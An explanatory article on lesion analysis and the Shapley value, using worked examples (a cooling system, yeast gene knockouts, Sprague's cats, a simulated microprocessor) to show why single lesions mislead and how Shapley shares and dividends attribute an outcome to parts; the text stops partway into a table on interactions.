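# Lesion analysis and the Shapley value: attributing a system's behaviour to its parts

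## What does it mean to attribute an outcome to a system's parts?

Lesion analysis is a way of inferring what a system's parts do by measuring how well the system still performs when one or more of them are disabled. Neurologists study brains this way, mostly through damage that illness or injury has already done. Geneticists delete genes from cells. Machine-learning researchers switch off pieces of artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connection strengths are learned from data.

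The Shapley value comes from game theory, the mathematical study of how agents with their own interests compete and cooperate. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied it to lesion data by treating the system's parts as the members and its performance as the earnings. The rule then assigns each part a share of the performance.

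A *part* is any unit of the system to which someone might attribute a share of the outcome, such as a brain region, a gene, a neuron, a connection between neurons, or an input to a model. The *outcome* is the measured quantity that needs explaining, such as a test score or a survival rate. A *lesion* is any intervention that disables a part. Geneticists usually call this a "knockout", and people who work on artificial networks call it an "ablation".

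### What to settle before measuring anything

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that three choices define each of 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the effects. Attributing a brain's behaviour to its parts also requires choosing what the parts are, whereas a model's inputs are already listed.

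More than one list of parts is often defensible. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders and analysed it twice, once with the neurons as parts and once with the connections between them. A list can also omit parts that matter. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* uses 150 areas from a brain atlas as parts, plus one region for the rest of the brain, to capture contributions from tissue that the investigators had not singled out beforehand.

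An attribution depends on the chosen outcome as much as on the list of parts. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed laser experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans*. The parts were eight pairs of sensory neurons, and the outcome was the worm's success in reaching a chemical. The neurons' shares of that success changed with the chemical. A neuron's contribution to behaviour is therefore undefined until someone specifies the behaviour and how to score it.

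The result can also depend on how a part is removed, because different methods leave behind different damaged systems. A surgeon can cut tissue out or cool it so that it temporarily stops working, and a programmer can set a unit to zero or to its average value. In each case, the investigator intervenes on the part. Brain scans and measurements of gene activity only show which parts are active while the outcome occurs, which is weaker evidence. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gene's activity was at times only weakly related to its role in the cell. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-operator* expresses the difference between intervening and observing. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x, whereas P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to be x.

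The last choice is the state with which to compare the intact system. Kaufman and colleagues also studied how well yeast survives ultraviolet light, treating five DNA-repair genes as the parts and measuring survival relative to the normal strain. The relevant comparison there is with a strain that lacks only those five genes, and only the difference in survival between the two strains can be divided among the five. Zero is not always the natural baseline. In Space Invaders, an algorithm that picks its moves at random averages 148 points, and Fakhar and Hilgetag's network averaged 337. The shares assigned to the network's parts add up to 337, but with random play as the baseline they would add up to 189.

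### The coalition function

Take a cooling system with two pumps, A and B, and a valve, C. It delivers 100 units of cooling if the valve and at least one pump work. Otherwise it delivers nothing.

Let N be the set of all the parts, here {A, B, C}. A *coalition* S is the set of parts that stay intact while the others are lesioned, so three parts give eight coalitions. The *coalition function* v(S) is the outcome when exactly the parts in S are intact. So v(N) is the performance of the undamaged system, and v(∅) is the performance with every listed part lesioned. Kaufman and colleagues observe that an experiment with combined lesions has the same form as a coalitional game in game theory.

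| Intact parts S | Lesioned parts | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | A, B, C | 0 |
| A | B, C | 0 |
| B | A, C | 0 |
| C | A, B | 0 |
| A, B | C | 0 |
| A, C | B | 100 |
| B, C | A | 100 |
| A, B, C | none | 100 |

Each additional part doubles the number of rows in the table. The five yeast genes need 32 rows and the eight pairs of worm neurons need 256, so most investigators have filled in much less than the full table.

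The commonest economy is the *single-lesion effect*, the loss when one part i is missing from an otherwise intact system:

v(N) − v(N without i)

For the valve this is 100 − 0 = 100. For either pump it is 100 − 100 = 0. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference: find two cases that agree in everything except one circumstance, and credit that circumstance with the difference in the result. One can also go to the opposite extreme and ask what a part achieves when it alone is intact:

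v({i}) − v(∅)

In the cooling system this is 0 for all three parts, because neither a pump nor a valve delivers anything without the other.

These two measures are graded versions of necessity and sufficiency. A part is necessary if the outcome fails without it. The valve is necessary and neither pump is, although the system needs at least one of them. A part is sufficient if it can produce the outcome alone. No single part can do so here, but the pairs {A, C} and {B, C} are each sufficient. Both tests fix the state of the other parts, which all work when the single-lesion effect is measured and are all broken when a part is tested alone.

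Most rows of the table lie between those extremes. When only the valve is intact, adding pump A raises the cooling from 0 to 100, but neither elementary measure of pump A uses that pair of rows. The *marginal contribution* of part i to the coalition S is the difference v(S with i) − v(S). As Covert and colleagues point out, each elementary measure uses only one marginal contribution. The Shapley value averages a part's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

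The values from either elementary measure also need not add up to the outcome. In the cooling system the single-lesion effects total 100, but only because the valve accounts for all of it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A toy network with inputs a and b computes a + b − a×b. Its parts are the four routes from input to output. One carries a directly and another carries b directly. The other two, one from each input, run through a middle unit and jointly supply the product term.

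When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Cutting a direct route lowers the output by 1, so its effect is 1. Cutting either route through the middle unit removes the whole product term and raises the output by 1, so its effect is −1. The four single-lesion effects are therefore 1, 1, −1 and −1, which sum to 0. If we instead keep only one route at a time, each direct route gives an output of 1 and each route through the middle unit gives 0, because a product needs both its factors. These outputs sum to 2. The true output of 1 lies between the two sums because the first counts the product term twice and the second omits it.

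### From Broca to the Shapley value

In the late eighteenth century the physician Franz Gall assigned abilities and character traits to separate regions of the brain and tried to read them from bumps on the skull. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested localisation by operating on animals. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, his instruments were too crude for precise lesions, so he removed large structures. Loss of the cerebellum destroyed balance and coordination, loss of the cerebrum destroyed movement and judgement, and Flourens concluded that mental functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. A single patient turned opinion the other way. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* recounts that Louis Leborgne entered the Bicêtre hospital in 1839, aged 30, after suddenly losing his speech. He could say only "tan". In *Loss of Speech, Chronic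 Softening and Partial Destruction*, Paul Broca (1861) reported that the autopsy found a cavity large enough for a hen's egg in the left frontal lobe, with softened tissue well beyond it. Broca singled out the frontal lobe because the damage there looked oldest, and for about eleven years the patient had lost only his speech. His argument was sensible, but he was reconstructing two decades of illness from one dead brain. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* records that Pierre Marie attacked the argument early in the next century on the grounds that the damage was too extensive and the examination inadequate.

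Localisation nevertheless prevailed for a time. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described language disorders that followed damage outside Broca's area, although *Language and language disorders* notes that the region now named after him was at first identified from one patient. According to *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, he argued that complex functions such as language arise when simpler sensory, motor and association processes interact, rather than being housed in one region. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* reports that a public debate in 1881 between Friedrich Goltz, who doubted localisation, and David Ferrier, who defended it, seemed to settle the matter in Ferrier's favour. The American psychologist Karl Lashley later spent some thirty years cutting into the brains of trained animals to find where a memory is stored, and did not find it. *Lashley,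 Karl (1890-1958)* reprints a passage in which he wrote that the evidence sometimes made him feel "that learning is just not possible". W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes the two principles he drew from this work. *Equipotentiality* means that any intact part can apparently take over what the destroyed parts had done, and *mass action* means that performance declines in proportion to the extent of the injury. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarises his position by 1950 as the view that memories are distributed, though within functional areas of the cortex.

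Geneticists faced a similar difficulty. Kaufman and colleagues remark that the great majority of perturbation studies in biology had disturbed one element at a time, often with little visible effect, and they suggest duplicate genes, alternative pathways and overlapping functions as reasons. The obvious response is to lesion several parts at once, but researchers then need a way to turn the results into one number per part. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) proposed an algorithm that estimates contributions from a small set of lesions and predicts the effects of others. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) tested *functional contribution analysis* on the neural networks of evolved artificial agents. This method assigns the contribution values that best predict performance after multiple lesions. *Fair Attribution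 of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) drew on game theory for *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis*, or MSA, which computes each part's Shapley value from the outcomes of many combined lesions. The paper applied MSA to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey and to experiments in which researchers had temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applied it to a much larger system, Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with tens of billions of parameters.

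### Contribution, computation and removal

The question "What does this part do?" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement over localisation comes from people answering different versions of it.

Sometimes the questioner wants to know what would happen without the part. This may be all that matters to a surgeon planning an operation. A lesion shows this directly, provided the rest of the system is in the state the questioner has in mind. For example, losing pump A makes no difference while pump B works, but it removes all 100 units of output if B has already failed.

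A part's contribution is its share of what the whole system achieves, and no single experiment measures that share. Calculating it requires both the eight measured values of v and a rule for dividing joint results. Two people who agree on every row of the table can still disagree about the rule. For example, someone who credits pump A with some of the cooling, even though its single-lesion effect is zero, is making a judgement that the measurements alone don't settle.

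It is even harder to infer from lesions what a part computes, or more generally how it works. If the valve were replaced with a fuse that carries the current for both pumps, all eight numbers would stay the same, although a fuse and a valve work very differently. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe a well-known demonstration by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who simulated a microprocessor, disabled each transistor in turn, and checked whether the processor could still boot various games. They found transistors whose loss disrupted specific games. A lesion study of a brain might well have reported such parts as being "for" those games. Jonas and Kording called the result "grossly misleading", because a transistor implements a simple function and is not specific to any one behaviour.

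The neurologist's traditional safeguard, the *double dissociation*, does not help here. It requires that a lesion to one region impair behaviour X but spare Y, and that a lesion to another region impair Y but spare X. Investigators then infer that the two regions contribute independently to the two behaviours. Two transistors would meet this standard if losing one stopped only one game and losing the other stopped only a different game.

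## Why does removing one part at a time mislead?

An investigator who removes only one part at a time cannot tell whether the parts depend on each other, because the system is never tested with two parts missing. In a system of two parts, A and B, the only missing measurement is the score with both removed, but it can change the whole interpretation. In the table below, the intact system always scores 100, and "effect" means the single-lesion effect.

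| Relation between A and B | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | Effect of A | Effect of B | Sum of effects | Loss when both go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Redundancy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Mutual inhibition | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

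Two parts are *independent* when each adds the same amount whatever the state of the other, as two lamps do when they light a room. The single-lesion effects are then enough to determine what each part contributes.

When two parts are *redundant*, either can do the whole job, so removing only one has no effect, even though removing both makes the system fail. Removing one part at a time therefore can't distinguish redundant parts from parts that do nothing.

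*Synergy* occurs when parts achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. A nut and a bolt hold nothing separately, so removing either one eliminates the whole outcome, and the two effects add up to 200% of it.

Under *mutual inhibition*, each part counteracts the other. For example, a needle hangs straight down with a spring pulling on it from each side. If someone cuts one spring, the other pulls the needle aside. Cutting the second spring undoes this damage, and the needle hangs straight again. Single lesions give the springs the same scores as the nut and bolt, even though the needle works without its springs.

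The *interaction* between the parts is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. It is zero only in the first row.

If single-lesion effects don't add up to v(N) − v(∅), the parts must interact, but parts can also interact when the effects do add up. The cooling system's effects of 0, 0 and 100 sum to its total output only because two errors cancel. If the pumps were a single unit, that unit and the valve would behave like the nut and bolt, with effects of 100 each and a sum of 200. With two interchangeable pumps instead, removing either one alone has no effect, so the sum falls back to 100.

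### Lesions that restore sight

In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague described a brain that behaved much like the needle and springs, in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*. Cats that lost a large area of cortex on one side, including the visual cortex, became blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Their vision in that half returned when Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, or cut the connection between the two colliculi. The colliculi, one on each side of the midbrain, help to turn the eyes and head towards what an animal sees. Until then, the blindness was generally thought to be permanent and to come from the loss of the cortex itself.

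Sprague concluded that the first lesion had depressed the colliculus on the same side, and that inhibition from the opposite colliculus kept it depressed. Neurologists call such a disturbance in intact tissue far from a lesion *diaschisis*. From the cortical lesion alone, almost anyone would have concluded that the cats needed that cortex to respond to things on the affected side, but the second lesion showed that they could respond without it. How much sight they regained is less clear, since a later review, *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function*, describes the deficit as one of visually guided attention.

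Sprague's own explanation also credited the wrong part. *Seeing without a Scene* reports that orienting does not return when the opposite colliculus is injected with ibotenic acid, which inactivates nerve cells but spares fibres passing through. Removing the colliculus destroys its cells and also cuts inhibitory fibres that start in another structure, the substantia nigra, and cross the midline through the colliculus. Because the acid does not restore orienting, the review attributes the recovery to the cutting of these fibres.

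Cooling experiments show that the effect does not depend on permanent surgery. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* describes cats that ignored one side of space while an area of parietal cortex was cold. Cooling the matching area in the other hemisphere as well reversed the neglect.

The same structures can also compensate for each other's loss. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which monkeys with damage to the superior colliculus alone detected visual targets as well as before. Removing the primary visual cortex impaired detection, but the monkeys partly recovered over a month or two. Monkeys with both lesions were completely blind in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected. So a second lesion to a colliculus can restore vision or abolish it, depending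 on which colliculus is damaged, and neither result can be predicted from the first lesion.

Paradoxical recoveries occur in people too. *Unilateral spatial neglect recovery after sequential strokes* (Vuilleumier, 1996) describes a patient with severe *neglect*, a failure to attend to one side of space, after a stroke in the right parietal lobe. The neglect abruptly disappeared after a second stroke, in the left frontal lobe. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* reports an adult with a midbrain tumour whose neglect cleared after further damage to a superior colliculus. These are single cases, and nobody chose where the damage fell, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiments on cats.

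In healthy volunteers, magnetic pulses applied through the skull can briefly disrupt a patch of cortex, creating a "virtual lesion". Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret (2006), in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans*, reviewed studies in which such pulses improved people's attention. The usual explanation is that each hemisphere inhibits the other, so disrupting one releases the other from inhibition. A part whose removal improves performance has a negative single-lesion effect, but it may still be useful in another task.

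Mutual suppression also occurs in much smaller systems. In the roundworm, Kaufman and colleagues found that the pair of sensory neurons most important for reaching a chemical and a second pair each contributed less when the other was intact. This held for three of the four chemicals they analysed. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a few pairs in their game-playing network in which a second lesion restored performance.

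### How many genes do single knockouts miss?

The visual system shows that interactions can mislead, but not how often they do. The frequency is easier to measure in yeast, because geneticists can delete its genes systematically and researchers can use a computer model to test combinations too numerous to test in a laboratory.

Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, used a model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. The model calculates the fastest growth that the cell's chemical reactions allow on a given supply of nutrients. Knocking out a gene removes the enzyme it codes for, and the model then calculates the fastest growth possible by any remaining route.

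Only 101 genes were essential, meaning that losing any one of them was lethal. The team then knocked out every pair of non-essential genes, along with two million random groups of three and two million of four. They counted a lethal group only if no smaller group within it was lethal. The fraction of possible groups that were lethal shrank as the groups grew, but the number of lethal groups rose about tenfold with each added gene, to some 200,000 groups of four. A biologist cannot tell from a list of 200,000 lethal groups how much any one gene matters, so the team turned to Shapley values.

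| | Single knockouts | Multiple knockouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genes found to contribute to growth | 131 | 215 |
| Genes found to contribute to making at least one cell constituent | 148 | 341 |
| Gene-and-constituent links found | 970 | more than 2,600 |

For growth, single knockouts missed at least a third of the contributing genes, but the missed genes mattered little in total because the essential genes held about 95% of the shares. Single knockouts did much worse when Deutscher and colleagues asked which genes help to make each of 41 constituents of the cell, such as particular amino acids and lipids. For some constituents, single knockouts found only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes held only 40% of the shares.

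Growth looks simpler because a cell needs every constituent to grow. A gene that is indispensable for even one constituent is therefore indispensable for growth, and such genes receive most of the credit.

A 2006 study by the same group found a larger gap. Multiple knockouts showed that 74% of the genes in the yeast model had some function, whereas single knockouts showed that only 13% were essential. That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a gene can contribute to growth without being essential. The 2008 comparison of 131 genes with 215 uses the same standard for both counts.

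All these figures come from a simulation, and models of this type tend to overestimate what a cell can do. A real cell may not switch to the best alternative route after losing a gene, in which case single knockouts would reveal more than they do in the model. But redundancy also occurs in real cells. In laboratory tests of about 600,000 pairs of yeast genes, losing both genes was lethal for roughly 4,000 pairs. These pairs involved about 1,000 genes, almost all of them non-essential individually.

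Random mutations will rarely destroy both a gene and its backup, so one could argue that a gene with a backup really is less important. This argument, which Deutscher and colleagues acknowledge, is a good one if the question is how much damage the next mutation will do, but it does not help explain how the cell makes an amino acid.

### Every transistor, one at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion analysis on a simulated microprocessor, where neither the messiness of real brains nor sparse data could explain misleading results. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in early home computers, and they worked from a map of its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. They ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it. For each lesion, they forced one transistor permanently on and checked whether the system got far enough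 to draw the first frame of the game.

Lesioning any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while lesioning any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 transistors were each necessary for exactly two games, and 186 for exactly one. The last group includes those that might be called "*Donkey Kong* transistors", but Jonas and Kording doubted that the pattern would carry over to other games.

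Jonas and Kording accept that differences between the brain and the chip call for caution about their analogy. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a much larger scale. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of these differences make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, it is deterministic, and experimenters can manipulate every part of it.

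The reply is persuasive against the view that more data or cleaner lesions would be enough. It is less persuasive on specialisation, because Jonas and Kording themselves say that the parts of a large mammal's brain are far more specialised than the processor's. A brain region that matters for only one behaviour may therefore be a better clue to function than a transistor that matters for only one game.

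The size of the removed parts also matters. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card works. Jonas and Kording similarly allow that lesioning a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they would not call that understanding.

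Fakhar and Hilgetag cite the microprocessor study as a reason to lesion parts in combination. The study supports this only indirectly, because Jonas and Kording never lesioned two transistors together. Combined lesions might have shown which of the 1,565 transistors that seemed harmless to remove had backups, but would not by themselves have revealed that a group of transistors adds numbers. Jonas and Kording instead suggest making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, so that a lesion disrupts one known computation.

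### Why a double dissociation does not escape

A double dissociation adds a second task, but it still consists of two single lesions. Suppose part Z aims an animal's eyes, while X pulls the gaze to the right and Y pulls it equally hard to the left. The two tasks are finding targets on the right and finding targets on the left.

| Condition | Targets found on the right (%) | Targets found on the left (%) |
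| --- | --- | --- |
| All parts intact | 100 | 100 |
| X lesioned | 0 | 100 |
| Y lesioned | 100 | 0 |
| X and Y lesioned | 100 | 100 |

Z finds targets on both sides, and X and Y matter only because each counteracts the other. But the middle two rows form a perfect double dissociation, from which an investigator would normally infer that X finds targets on the right, that Y finds them on the left, and that the two work independently. The investigator discovers the mistake only by lesioning both X and Y in the same animal.

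The problem also arises in models based on real anatomy. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to a network of connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. They tracked how the loss of activity spread from each lesion, then applied the usual rules of inference to the results. Every rule they tried, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. Young and colleagues had earlier built models of orienting that reproduced the paradoxical effects of real lesions, and had reached the same conclusion about double dissociations. A simulation can't show how often the error occurs in patients.

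### When single lesions are good enough

Single lesions are enough to show the effect of losing one part, which a surgeon might need to know when planning an operation. They are also enough when the parts do not interact, because each part then makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition of the others, so its single-lesion effect equals its Shapley value.

Real systems seldom meet that condition exactly, but some come close. Deutscher and colleagues found single knockouts quite accurate for tasks in which essential genes accounted for most of the performance. Even for growth, though, the contributions calculated from single knockouts were off by 45% on average, so a method can identify the main contributors and still give the wrong size for many contributions.

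A large single-lesion effect is more informative than a small one. It shows that the intact system depends on the part in some way, although Sprague's cats show that the part need not perform the function itself. A null result shows only that the rest of the system can produce the behaviour without the part.

Lesioning parts in pairs and checking whether the losses add up reveals the redundancy between two pumps, but not among three. If three pumps are interchangeable, any two can fail without loss, so the pumps would seem to do nothing in every single or paired lesion. In the yeast model, Deutscher and colleagues had to knock out between four and ten genes at a time, depending on the complexity of the task, to get an accurate picture.

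## How does the Shapley value share out an outcome?

Lesioning parts in many combinations produces a long table of scores. The Shapley value reduces the table to one number per part, a weighted average of the part's marginal contributions to the coalitions it can join. The weight for each coalition comes from adding the parts in a random order.

### Averaging over every order

Suppose both pumps and the valve in the cooling system are broken, and an engineer repairs them one at a time. After each repair, she measures the cooling and credits any change to the part she just repaired. If she repairs pump A, then pump B, then the valve, there is no cooling until the last repair, so the valve gets all 100 units. If she repairs the valve, then pump A, then pump B, pump A gets all 100 units and pump B gets none.

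The credit depends on the order, and nothing about the system makes one order more correct than another. The Shapley value is the average over all of them. Three parts have six orders:

| Order of repair | Credit to pump A | Credit to pump B | Credit to valve C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
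| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

Each pump has a single-lesion effect of zero but a share of 16.7, because in one of the six orders it is added after the valve and before the other pump. The valve has a single-lesion effect of 100 but a share of 66.7, because in two of the orders it is added first, when no pump is working yet.

The repairs are only a way to do the calculation. All six rows come from the same eight values of v, assuming that the score depends on which parts are intact and not on the order in which they broke or recovered. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

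### The same average without the orders

Going through every order is wasteful, because many orders repeat the same comparison. The eight pairs of worm neurons have 40,320 orders but only 256 coalitions. It is quicker to count how often each comparison occurs, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain. Let n be the number of parts and |S| the number of parts in the coalition S. For part i to join exactly the coalition S, the members of S must all come before i and the other parts must all come after it. The members of S can line up in |S|! ways, and the parts after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. (The factorial 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! equals 1.) Since there are n! orders in total, the share of part i is

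φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. For the valve, the calculation is:

| Coalition S that the valve joins | Orders, out of 6 | Weight | Marginal contribution of the valve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1/6 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | 100 |
| A, B | 2 | 1/3 | 100 |

The weighted sum is again 66.7.

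In a random order, part i is equally likely to take any of the n positions, so coalitions of each size receive the same total weight, 1/n. The single-lesion effect, which is the part's marginal contribution when all the others are present, therefore has a weight of 1/n, and so does what the part achieves alone. With eight pairs of worm neurons, the single-lesion effect of a pair has a weight of one eighth, and the other seven eighths go to comparisons between worms that already lack at least one other pair.

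The *Banzhaf value*, which Sarpong and Commey mention as an alternative to the Shapley value, gives every coalition the same weight. In the cooling system it assigns 25 to each pump and 75 to the valve, for a total of 125, although the system delivers only 100.

### Four conditions that leave one rule

The argument for Shapley's weights is that they give the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The usual statement of this result assumes that v(∅) = 0.

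| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the outcome of the intact system. | Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) |
| Symmetry | Two parts that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares. | If v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S containing neither, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Null player | A part that never makes any difference gets nothing. | If v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
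| Additivity | If a score is the sum of two other scores, a part's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two. | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

Additivity means that if a network plays two games, each neuron's share of the combined score equals its share of the first score plus its share of the second.

Authors name and group the axioms differently. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list has three axioms, because his efficiency axiom also covers parts that make no difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for what most authors call efficiency.

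Averaging over orders meets all four conditions. Within any one order, the credits add up to the difference between the intact system's score and the fully lesioned system's score. Interchangeable parts receive equal credit because they occupy each position equally often. A part that never makes a difference earns zero in every order, and when two scores are added together, each part's marginal contributions add too.

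Proving that no other rule meets the axioms takes more work. The proof that Sarpong and Commey outline starts with a simple kind of system, in which the outcome is c if every part in some set T is intact and zero otherwise. Game theorists call this a *unanimity game*. A nut and bolt are an example with two parts. Parts outside T make no difference, so by the null-player axiom they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to c. These three axioms therefore fix each member's share at c divided by the number of parts in T.

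The last step is to build every other system out of these simple ones. We first give each single part a payoff equal to what it achieves alone. Then, working up from pairs to the full set N, we give each set whatever payoff, positive or negative, makes up the difference between its score and the total payoffs of the smaller sets inside it. Only one payoff fits each set, so any coalition function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The first three axioms fix each part's share in every game of the sum, and by additivity its share in the original system is the total of those shares.

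Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms determine the value uniquely even when applied only to the game in question, its subgames, and the sums and differences of those subgames. A subgame here is the same system with some of its parts permanently lesioned. Additivity is the axiom that needs more than one system, so someone who studies a single brain might object to a proof that depends on all other possible games. Neyman's result largely answers that objection. Uniqueness is still only as persuasive as the axioms, and the proof does not establish whether they suit brains or networks.

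### When the fully lesioned system still scores

If v(∅) is not zero, every order starts from v(∅) instead of from nothing, and the shares add up to

v(N) − v(∅)

In the extreme case of the needle between two springs, the score is 100 with both springs, 100 with neither and 0 with only one. Adding both springs leaves the score unchanged, so their shares must total 0. Each spring changes the score by −100 when added first and by +100 when added second, which averages to a share of 0. It still isn't a null player, because adding it always changes the score. A share of 0 can mean either that a part does nothing or that its helpful and harmful effects cancel.

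The baseline matters in real analyses too. Fakhar and Hilgetag read a share of 80 as about 23% of their game-playing network's score of 337, which is right only if the network scores zero with every part lesioned. If the fully lesioned network did as well as random play, a share of 80 would be 42% of the 189 points above that baseline.

### Dividends

The payoffs in the uniqueness proof are useful in their own right. Game theorists call them *dividends*. The dividend of a set of parts is what the set achieves beyond the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. With a(T) for the dividend of T,

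a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S)

where the sum runs over every set S inside T, including T itself and the empty set. Conversely, v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside S.

In the cooling system, no part delivers anything alone, so each single part has a dividend of zero. Pump A and the valve together deliver 100, so the set AC has a dividend of 100, and BC has the same. The two pumps deliver nothing without the valve, so AB has a dividend of zero. These dividends add up to 200, but the intact system delivers only 100 because the second pump adds nothing, so the dividend of ABC is −100.

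The uniqueness argument also gives a quick way to calculate the shares, by splitting each dividend equally among the members of its set.

| Dividend | Pump A | Pump B | Valve C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC: 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| BC: 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| ABC: −100 | −33.3 | −33.3 | −33.3 |
| Share | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

Dividends also explain why single-lesion effects often don't sum to the total outcome. Removing a part eliminates the dividend of every set that contains it, so the part's single-lesion effect is the sum of those dividends. Adding up the effects of all the parts therefore counts the dividend of a three-part set three times, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally among the three parts.

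The toy network that computes a + b − a×b shows the difference. When both inputs are 1, each direct route has a dividend of 1, and the two routes through the middle unit have a joint dividend of −1. The Shapley value splits that −1 equally between the two routes instead of assigning all of it to each. The shares are therefore 1, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the true output of 1.

Kaufman and colleagues used dividends to describe the yeast genes that help cells to survive ultraviolet light. They had data for 21 knockout experiments and predicted the scores of the missing combinations, so the dividends are partly estimates. Five genes have 32 possible sets, which is too many to interpret, and the team kept only the sets with large, statistically significant dividends. Six remained:

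| Set of genes | Dividend, as a proportion of normal survival |
| --- | --- |
| *RAD18*, *REV3* | 0.26 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24* | 0.17 |
| *RAD18*, *ELG1* | 0.12 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *RAD24* | 0.20 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *ELG1* | 0.15 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24*, *ELG1* | 0.10 |

Splitting these dividends equally gives *RAD18* a share of 42.5%, *REV3* 24.7%, *RAD24* 18.5% and *ELG1* 14.3%. The fifth gene, *CTF18*, belongs to none of the six sets, although it has a share of 4% in the full analysis. *RAD18* belongs to all six, so in this simplified description its loss removes all the survival that the genes provide. Its single-lesion effect is therefore 100%, more than twice its share. The single-lesion effects of the four genes add up to 245%.

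The list of dividends is more informative than the four percentage shares that come from it, and it let Kaufman and colleagues draw two inferences that the shares could not support. *REV3* codes for an enzyme that copies damaged DNA, and *RAD24* and *ELG1* probably help to load the ring-shaped clamp that holds such enzymes in place. *RAD24* and *ELG1* both have substantial dividends in sets without *REV3*, so Kaufman and colleagues inferred that at least one other copying enzyme takes part in the repair, and proposed a candidate. *REV3* also has a large dividend with *RAD18* alone, and one of their explanations was that the cell has clamp loaders besides the ones they studied.

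### Measuring interactions

Equal splitting hides the kind of cooperation behind a share. For two parts, the interaction is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

This is what B adds when A is intact, minus what B adds when A is lesioned. Applied to the four basic relations between two parts, the shares and interactions are:

| Relation | Both intact | Only A | Only B | Neither | Share of A | Share of B | Interaction |
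| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
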